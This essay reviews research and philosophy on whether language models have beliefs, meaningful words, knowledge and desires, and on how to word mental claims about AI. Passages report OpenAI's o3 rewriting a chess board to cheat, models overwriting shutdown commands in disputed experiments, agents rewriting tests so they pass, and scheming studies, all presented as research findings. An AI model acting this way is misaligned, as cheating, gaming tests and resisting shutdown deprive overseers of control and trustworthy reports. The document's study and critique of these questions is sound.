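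This is some of the best evidence for calling a model's states beliefs, because it covers inferences, stability and inner states at once. It also helps with the case of the doctor from 1700, by separating playing a part from being mistaken. A model behaves like someone playing a part if it takes on a claim from a prompt but drops it under questioning. If it still relies on the claim several steps later and defends it, it behaves like someone who is mistaken.

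### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't use evidence from inside a model to settle what kind of state they have found unless they also study the model's behaviour in many situations. They start from the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means taking it for granted when deciding what to do. A hiker who thinks rain is unlikely may still accept that it will rain when packing a bag. Acceptance depends on the stakes, so the same hiker may go without a coat on a five-minute walk. A belief about the weather should change with the forecast but not with the length of the walk.

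Acceptance could pass many of the tests for belief, because it affects what the model writes, may occur across many subjects, and has to be reasonably consistent with the model's other states. If a probe finds that a model treats a sentence as true, the model might believe the sentence or only accept it for the conversation. To tell which, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. For example, they could ask a chatbot whether a certain mushroom is edible, first for a quiz and then for somebody's dinner, and repeat both questions after giving it a new description of the mushroom.

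Friedman and Duede list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it has. They borrow an example from a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues about electric fish, which sense objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, whereas prey affects only a small area of the body. They then tried signals covering only a small area and discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain they would otherwise have missed.

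The argument is convincing against anyone who trains a probe on a list of sentences and then claims that the model has beliefs. It is a weaker reason to put behaviour first in every case. Researchers could run the same probe in the quiz and at dinner. Friedman and Duede grant that somebody might design a suitable dataset for this, though they think it would be a research project in itself. Behaviour is also ambiguous. If a chatbot withdraws a correct answer when a user objects, it may have changed its mind or said something it doesn't believe. A probe that had passed the earlier tests could help to decide between these, because its reading would change only if the chatbot had changed its mind.

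### Do the words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Most of this debate assumes that the outputs do have literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes the animal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, what she said depends on her intention and not on the most sensible interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages and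 something has to tie it to one of them. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal and to say the sentence because of a thought containing that concept.

They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even intentions of this modest kind. The program that prepares the text turns "bat" into the same numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its numbers as words. And since developers train the network to predict tokens, any beliefs it had would be about tokens.

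The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the calculation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each later layer updates a token's numbers using the tokens before it, so the activations for "bat" after "the cricketer picked up his" can differ from those after "the cave was home to a". The point about training is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours whatever helps people to have descendants, but most of our beliefs are about other things. The point about proteins applies to brains too, because neurons have no labels showing what their signals are about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that people's senses and actions connect their brains to bats, and that a model which has only processed text has no such connection.

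Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it can imitate either person in small talk. Then one of them invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. Bender and Koller think that the octopus can't understand this message. Goldstein and Levinstein find the case unclear. They point out that scientists study the patterns caused by things too small to see and form theories about those things, and that a clever enough reader of messages might do the same. The story also fits fewer systems now that many models take in pictures as well as text.

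Other philosophers deny that meaning requires intentions to refer to particular things. In an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy has no other beliefs about Peano. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke gives the example of naming your pet aardvark "Napoleon". When you use the name for your pet, you aren't saying anything about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some slight intention of this sort might be necessary, but see no clear argument that language models can't have it.

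Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means something different by them. A network trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and the same output, so the output doesn't depend on what the words mean. But many philosophers accept something similar about people. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, another planet has a different liquid in its rivers, and a person there whose brain is in the same state as yours means that liquid by "water", yet few people conclude that either person's words are meaningless.

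If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot's sentences have only what they call ersatz meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand shaped like an English sentence, you would read it as one, even though you knew the ant had said nothing. Similarly, when you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it writes "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", you pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the interpretation that is likely to teach you something.

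Meaningless output wouldn't by itself rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences by sound alone may not mean anything by them, but still has beliefs. Having no concepts or intentions of any kind would rule out belief, but the claim that language models have none is the least secure part of the argument.

### Does a language model know anything?

On most accounts, a person knows something only if they believe it, it is true, and they aren't right by luck. If a chatbot makes up a phone number that happens to be correct, it doesn't know the number. Its answers about capital cities are a better candidate for knowledge, because it learned them from many texts that were mostly right.

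Luck also matters for facts that change. Suppose developers finish training a model a week before an election, and it names the winner when somebody later asks who holds the office. The weights would have been the same if the other candidate had won. So the model also doesn't know the result in the technical sense used for computer networks, because its inner state is compatible with either outcome. If it looks up the result first, its activations depend on what it finds, and it has a much better claim to know.

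In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge, adapted them to language models, and found that AI researchers use the word inconsistently. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and more than a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models don't know things, 11% said that they do, and about a third said neither. Even a random sample of about 50 philosophers would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The respondents were also judging the models of 2024, and might answer differently today.

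A less demanding kind of knowledge may be enough for some purposes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of something if a single inner state causes all the responses that depend on it. Suppose a chatbot says that people in Paris pay in euros, that their children learn French at school, and that they vote for the French president. It has tacit knowledge that Paris is in France if one state causes all three answers, so that changing it would change them together, but not if it stored the answers as three unrelated sentences. Davies denied that neural networks have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that the design of current language models meets his conditions.

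Users can gain knowledge from a chatbot whichever account is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, although their view implies that a chatbot never tells anyone anything. On their view, a person who learns from a chatbot is like someone who reads a thermometer, and needs some reason to think the chatbot is reliable on the subject.

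## Does a language model want anything?

Beliefs alone don't make anybody do anything. A tourist who believes that the museum closes at five will hurry only if they also want to see it. Whether a language model wants anything therefore matters most when the model can act, for instance by running commands on a computer. People use "wants" for at least four different things:

| What "wants" refers to | Example | How to check |
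|---|---|---|
| A training objective: what the training program rewards | "It wants to predict the next word." | Read the training program |
| A stated preference: what the model picks when somebody asks | "It would rather have a parrot than a kayak." | Ask many times, in different ways |
| A stable tendency to reach an outcome by varied means | "It wants the program to pass its tests." | Get in the way and see what it does |
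| A felt desire | "It longs to be free." | Nobody has an agreed test |

When people ask whether a language model wants something, they usually mean the assistant, not the base network or a character the assistant plays. Wanting can mean having a stable tendency toward an outcome, stating preferences, or feeling something, and a system can have one of these without the others. A thermostat has a stable tendency to bring its sensor to a set temperature, but it states no preferences and presumably feels nothing.

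### What training rewards and what a model does

Developers often reward models in training for doing dull jobs, such as putting a list in alphabetical order. Concluding from this that the models want to do dull jobs would be the redescription fallacy again, since what the finished model tends to do is a separate question.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a shorter or a longer version of the same task, such as 5 or 10 items, and made each model do the version it chose. For the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, like sorting or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, like inventing metaphors. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Someone who inferred the tendency from the reward would not have expected this.

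The result doesn't show that models get bored. A long list gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so training for accuracy might lead to the same choices.

### Disturbing the outcome

Control theory suggests a way to test for a stable tendency. You guess which outcome the system is keeping in place, and work out how far a disturbance would move that outcome if the system did nothing about it. Then you apply the disturbance and measure how far the outcome actually moves:

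compensation = 1 − (actual change / expected change)

Suppose that opening a window would cool a room by 6 degrees if the furnace kept running as before, but the room cools by only half a degree. The compensation is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 92%. Measuring compensation turns the 1943 account of purpose as feedback towards a goal into an experiment. The test can also correct a first guess about what a system controls. The candle under the thermostat changed the room's temperature but not the sensor's, so the thermostat controls the sensor's temperature.

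The same test works on an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program so that it passes its tests. A researcher could delete a file the agent needs or make its usual editing command fail. If the agent finds another way and the program still passes, it has compensated. It may have been aiming at a program that works or only at passing the tests. To tell which, the researcher could also make the tests easy to alter and see whether the agent rewrites them, which would show that it was aiming only at passing.

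The test has limits when applied to a language model:

- A model that writes one answer and stops has no chance to compensate.
- An agent that fails to compensate may lack the skill rather than the goal.
- A disturbance often reaches the model as text, and an error message that suggests trying again works partly as an instruction.
- An agent that does compensate may only be following its prompt, and could drop the goal in the next conversation.
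- Passing says nothing about feelings, since a thermostat passes.

### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Much of the research on what models want has studied stated preferences instead, which are easier to collect. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always says "A" counts as indifferent.

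They then looked for a single scale of value, or utility, that would account for the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option just over 60% of the time.

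Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models, some of them disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting a utility curve for each country, U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A rate of ten requires a difference of 2.3 when a is 1, but only 0.23 when a is 0.1. If a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, the exchange rate can therefore be extreme even when those choices hardly favour either country.

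Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries. Mazeika and colleagues had expected that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright, and they took the forced choices to be more revealing. But forced choices can't distinguish a strong preference from a habit, like that of someone who always takes the left of two identical seats but doesn't mind which one they get.

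Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 survey questions about values. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. In another test, the models' ratings of job applicants' cover letters shifted when the prompt cast the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

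Other preferences are steadier. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four large models ranked films similarly across slightly different wordings of the question, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models' choices between risky prospects rarely form cycles, but treats this as separate from ignoring irrelevant details. The order of the options can matter much more in one version of a question than in another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested four models on choices between sooner and later rewards. When the prompt set no time horizon, they gave the same answer in either order at least 92% of the time. With some horizons, the figure for some models was under 10%.

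### One ranking or several?

Some inconsistency remains even when the wording and order stay the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven fairly small models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

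They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose that a model uses these three equally often:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

If a language model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. Anyone who saw only these totals would think the choices made no sense. Several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one, though a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in the runaway car case.

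The statistical test in this study assumes the same amount of noise for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, so failing the test doesn't strictly rule out their model. A lasting cycle like the one with the athlete does rule it out, because under their formula the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time. It is less clear that the extra rankings are competing values. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings to compare the populations of cities, where one answer is correct, so some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing.

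### Do the preferences affect anything else?

A model could rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices about countries, religions, animals and policies, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit. Then they asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

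| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or only a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since an appeal for effort improved their work. They also took into account what the sponsor would fund, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. So an aversion to harm, which developers train for, affected the writing, but the models' own rankings did not.

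This is strong evidence against treating a stated preference as a stable tendency to bring something about, but it covers only the quality of writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and their refusals. How researchers measure a preference also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe a model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do.

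### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers give a model a goal and measure how well it pursues it. A low score may only mean that the task was too hard, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score for its abilities − random score)

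Suppose a language model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give a height of 15 centimetres, and the model's abilities would allow 18. If it builds a tower of 17 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

The models could measure the blocks, but each reading was typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height. For a 10-centimetre block, that is an error of 1 centimetre, which averaging 16 readings would reduce to a quarter of a centimetre. The models took many readings when measuring was the whole task, but far fewer when it was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

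Some tasks tested how the models handled disturbances. In one, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones, and two of the eight models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still scored close to the most their abilities allowed. In another, the tower fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed across the tasks, but all date from early 2025 or before, and today's agents are far more capable. The method measures only how well a model pursues a goal given in its prompt, so it can't detect goals of the model's own.

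Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for tendencies that weren't specified in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

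They suspect the model learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The disturbance test could show whether seeking keys is a goal or a habit. If a wall blocked the direct path to the key and the agent went round it, that would be evidence of a tendency to get keys.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read a map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate. This suggests the model was often heading for the goal with a faulty map. But editing the activations in a single layer didn't change its moves, so it is not yet clear that the model uses the map the probe finds.

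### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, is repeating the mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this for a new phrase, but nobody had counted how often her combinations of signs meant nothing. Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without noticing.

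Summerfield and colleagues say the work on scheming also has too much anecdote, too few control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. One study they criticize counted how often models cheated at chess. They accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they might just have been bad moves.

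They also think that alarming stories can disguise ordinary instruction-following. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better. Nobody would call the model dangerous for wavering between the two, but many reports of scheming have the same form. In disputed experiments, models sometimes overwrote a command to shut themselves down. Clearer instructions about which order took priority removed some of the apparent resistance, which made confusion a more likely explanation for that part.

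Defenders of goal language reply that it helps people predict what capable agents do. This is Dennett's argument for the intentional stance, and it is stronger for an agent than for a thermostat, whose every action can be predicted from a simple rule. Nobody can work out an agent's next move by hand from billions of weights. But the assumption that the agent was trying to reach the goal square fitted 97% of its moves in Arghal and colleagues' smallest grids and 79% in their largest, regardless of the grid's orientation.

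That is a good reason to use goal language for what an agent does in a given task, but it doesn't answer Summerfield and colleagues' main worry, which is about predicting what a model will do elsewhere. They compare a model in an invented scenario to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us nothing about how the actor behaves at home. Researchers could settle whether the model has the supposed goal by predicting what a model with that goal would do in a very different setting, then counting how often it does so. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that AI scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they admit that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly.

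### Do language agents already have desires?

In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems have desires according to most leading theories of desire. They mean language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of what the agent has observed, plans to do and wants. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and changed its plans to suit them.

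| To desire something is ... | Does the agent desire the party? |
|---|---|
| to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true | Yes |
| to behave in a way that makes sense if you have that desire | Yes: otherwise little connects all those conversations |
| to have an inner representation of it that causes suitable behaviour | Yes: a sentence in its memory |
| to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so | No, if it has no conscious experience |

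The last of these theories is the only one in the table that requires a felt desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is mistaken, because a person could act purely out of duty without taking pleasure in it. They conclude that language agents may have wellbeing, since on many theories a being's life goes better when its desires are satisfied. They are less sure about language models on their own, whose desires may not be stable enough.

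Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own account of puppets causes some difficulty for their argument. They deny that a marionette has desires, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer's thoughts about those movements explain them. The same goes for characters in a novel. But the Smallville agent acts as it does because a language model was given a description of a character and predicted what that character would do. If the model has beliefs about the character, the agent looks like a marionette. To keep their conclusion, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would have to show that the model has no such beliefs, or that it differs from a puppeteer in some other way.

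A tendency to act is not always a desire that matters for wellbeing. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, without wanting to hear anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is truly attracted to something only if its tendency comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic aims. By that standard, the party planner could be attracted to sending invitations, but an agent that picked up a useless key out of habit would, like Quinn's man, have only a tendency to act.

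## How should claims about what AI models think be worded?

An experiment might establish whether an agent picked up a useless key out of habit or because getting keys was its goal. A journalist reporting the result still has to decide whether to write that the agent "wanted" the key. The word does harm if readers conclude something the experiment didn't find, such as that the agent felt longing. Critics of mental words for AI usually assume that readers do draw such conclusions, and several research groups have tested that assumption.

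### Do mental words mislead readers?

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 AI products and described each one twice, with and without human-like words. About 950 participants saw the products in pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like words. About 640 of them chose which product they would sooner trust for their own use. They picked the one with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The result was much the same when participants judged which product would give its users better output.

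Words such as "know" and "decide" seemed at first to be an exception. In the first round, Inie and colleagues used them to describe recommendation systems and personal assistants, and people chose those descriptions 56.5% of the time. In the second round, they used them to describe tutoring and shopping apps, and the figure fell to 49.8%. Descriptions of the recommendation systems and assistants, now written with action verbs such as "monitor", were still chosen 55% of the time. So people's preference probably depended more on the products than on the mental words.

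In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy compared calling the AI in cars "trustworthy", a word people also use for one another, with calling it "reliable". The choice of label made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the AI in imagined scenarios or how confident they felt about using it.

The results on responsibility are less clear. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the first version the program "made an error", and in the second the company's tool generated a bad recommendation. On a scale up to 100, the students rated the program's responsibility at an average of 50 in the first version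 and 49 in the second. In a statistical model that included experience with AI, students with little experience held the program more responsible in the first version (p = 0.032). In a similar model, the first version appeared to reduce the company's responsibility, although the company's average rating was slightly higher there (72 against 69). Because these results depend so much on the choice of statistical model, the study needs repeating with more people.

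*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) reports a clearer effect. People assigned more responsibility to an art program when the text described it as an artist than when the text called it an artist's tool. But the descriptions also differed in the role the program played in making the picture.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of wording alone, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They edited seven or eight pages of published articles into two versions with the same content. They wrote in one that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Each of the 718 participants read one version of this text or of a similar one about recommendation systems. Before and after reading, they answered questions about AI, including who is responsible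 for harm and whether humans might lose control of it.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the results are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With both technologies combined, the factors favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and their view of its impact on society became more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. So the experiment could detect at least a large change of opinion after one reading.

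The questions didn't cover whether AI systems have minds, which is where mental words seem most likely to mislead. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Their 470 participants watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video, and then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities on a seven-point scale. The companion group's average was 2.76, against 2.40 for the others. The difference remained when the five capacities mentioned in the companion video were excluded, and appeared again among 604 new participants nine months later. But the videos differed in their claims about language models as well as in their wording, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

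Believing that a model has more of a mind did not make people rely on it more. In the second experiment, participants agreed with a chatbot's answers 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had watched. When an answer contradicted itself, those who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

The choice of mental words may also matter. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feeling to it were slightly less likely to. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that writers who worry about people relying too much on a model should be more careful with "knows" and "reasons" than with "feels".

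Together, the experiments are evidence against a large immediate effect of mental words on trust or opinions. Each tested people in a single session, so years of reading such words could still have an effect.

### How common are these words?

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured human-like language in research papers without a list of words. They took sentences about a model, system or network, hid that noun, and used a small language model to calculate how well different pronouns would fit in its place:

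A = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.3 and "it" has 0.2, then A is the logarithm of 1.5, which is above zero, so the sentence counts as human-like. An abstract counts if it has at least one such sentence.

The share of such abstracts among computer science papers rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. The share among papers on large language models rose from just over 40% to 48%. A graph in the same paper shows considerably lower percentages, so the rise is more certain than the levels. In an archive of computational linguistics papers, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. The score isn't specific to mental words, and longer abstracts have more chances to be counted.

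News writers may humanize AI less than critics suppose. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University looked for verbs like "think" and "know" in news stories about AI, SciTechDaily reported. They were surprised to find that the stories did not typically describe AI in human terms, according to News From The States. In context, even "learns" didn't always imply that the technology was like a person, so simply counting such verbs would exaggerate how often news stories humanize AI.

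### Should writers avoid mental words?

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to wording that implies AI systems have mental abilities. They say even words for failure can mislead, because saying that a system "ignored" something implies that it could have paid attention. They also object to sentences that present the system as the one acting, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", because these leave out the people who built it and use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises the same concern about laws worded so that tools "make" consequential decisions.

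Other critics object to particular terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that "hallucination" suggests a system that knows the truth but is momentarily erratic. It also cites Kambhampati and colleagues, who want researchers to stop using "thoughts" for the text a model produces before its answer. Ibrahim and Cheng add that a word can limit the remedies researchers consider. Researchers who call a model's excessive agreement "sycophancy" may try prompts about independence, as if advising a timid employee, and overlook others.

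The experiments on readers weaken the claim that mental words mislead the public, but they don't affect all of these arguments. For example, a law that describes a tool as making decisions doesn't specify who is responsible for them, whatever readers believe about the tool's mind.

Avoiding mental words also has drawbacks. Bender and Inie write that AI doesn't make "mistakes" or actually answer questions. Following this as a rule would make it awkward to report that Othello-GPT's illegal predictions are more common just after a pass, or that a chatbot names the wrong capital. A programmer who reads that a coding agent "now expects the fault to be in the second file" can predict its next step, but couldn't do so from a list of activations. A reader who has only heard that language models produce probable words may not expect one to repair a large program by itself.

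Ibrahim and Cheng accept much of this. They note that comparing models with people has led to useful methods, such as prompting a model to work through problems step by step, and that familiar words help people without technical training join policy debates. They recommend using both kinds of description.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose that a writer wants to improve the sentence "The model knows the capitals of Europe."

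| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the word | The model "knows" (or knows*) the capitals. | Readers can't tell which part of the usual meaning to drop. |
| Define it by a measurement | The model named the right capital in 98 of 100 trials, with varied wording. | It covers only what somebody measured. |
| Name the mechanism | After each question, the network gives the right capital the highest probability. | It soon becomes unreadable for anything complicated. |
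| Name the use | People can use the model to look up capitals. | It leaves out how reliable the model is. |
| Agree on what carries over | "Knows", said of a model, implies reliable answers and inferences, but not awareness. | It works only if writers and readers share the agreement. |

An asterisk is useful when the writer also defines the marked word, as Schwitzgebel did with "belief*", though he expects people to drop the asterisk. Writers usually don't define the words they put in scare quotes, so readers can tell that the writer has doubts but not what they are.

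Claims in contracts and laws are best worded as measurements, because somebody has to check them. A contract could state the share of apples a system identifies in photographs taken in a given light, rather than promise that the system "sees apples". The danger is that people later read "the system sees apples" in a summary and infer that it would notice an apple on the floor.

Naming the mechanism works well for simple devices and for some individual outputs of a model. "The model produced a false statement that resembles true ones in its training text" is clearer than "the model hallucinated", if that is what happened. But when nobody has traced the mechanism, naming one can be as speculative as attributing a belief to the model.

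Bender and Inie prefer to describe models by their use, saying what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". They present this as an answer to McDermott's old complaint about program names. This wording brings people back into the description, but it is hard to apply to behaviour that nobody wanted, such as an agent rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass.

The last remedy in the table comes from the philosopher Charles Rathkopf. In *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?* (2026), he argues that some mental descriptions of language models can be literally true, because a system can have some human mental properties without having them all. These descriptions still mislead, because ordinary mental words carry assumptions about agency, stability, reciprocity and accountability that current systems don't support. He therefore calls for new "construals", shared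 ways of saying which parts of our picture of the human mind apply to a model.

Deception is his test case. When we say that a colleague deceived us, we usually assume that the colleague had a reason, may do it again, and deserves blame. For AI, researchers could, for example, use the word to mean only that a system produced a false statement because of the effect it would have on the user, without implying that the system deserves blame or would do the same elsewhere. "The model deceived the user" could then be literally true, and researchers would know what they had to prove.

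Rathkopf's proposal is the most promising of these for words that people will keep using anyway, because it specifies what readers should infer, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Brain researchers have used "represents" for decades, yet the survey of their usage found that they were unsure when to apply it. AI researchers would probably have to state their construals in each paper before anyone could rely on them.

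### Three sentences rewritten

A writer can use the replacement test to choose between a weaker and a stronger version of a mental claim. If everything the writer then infers also follows from a causal correlation, the weaker version is enough.

| Ordinary sentence | As a causal correlation | As a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer. | The model nearly always answers this question correctly, because the answer was in its training text. | The model has an inner state that stands for the answer, and relies on it in other tasks too. |
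| It thinks it is being tested. | The model refuses harmful requests more often when the prompt looks like a test. | The model represents the conversation as a test, and refuses more often because of that. |
| It wants to please. | The model agrees with an opinion more often if the user has expressed it. | The model tends to win the user's approval by whatever means will work. |

Researchers can test the weaker version of "the model knows the answer" by asking the question in many wordings and counting the right answers. To support the claim that the model answers correctly because its training text contained the answer, they could compare it with a model trained on the same text without the passages that contain the answer. The stronger version needs evidence from inside the network. If researchers edit the state that supposedly places Paris in France so that it places Paris in Italy, the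 model should also say that schools in Paris teach in Italian. The unedited model should keep its answer when a user objects but offers no evidence.

The weaker version of the claim "the model thinks it is being tested" is that signs of a test affect the model's behavior. Checking this requires pairs of prompts that make the same request and differ only in those signs, such as an obviously invented company name. If the model refuses 90% of the requests with the signs and 70% of those without, the signs affect how often it refuses. This doesn't establish that the model has classified the conversation as a test, since an invented name might affect refusals in some other way.

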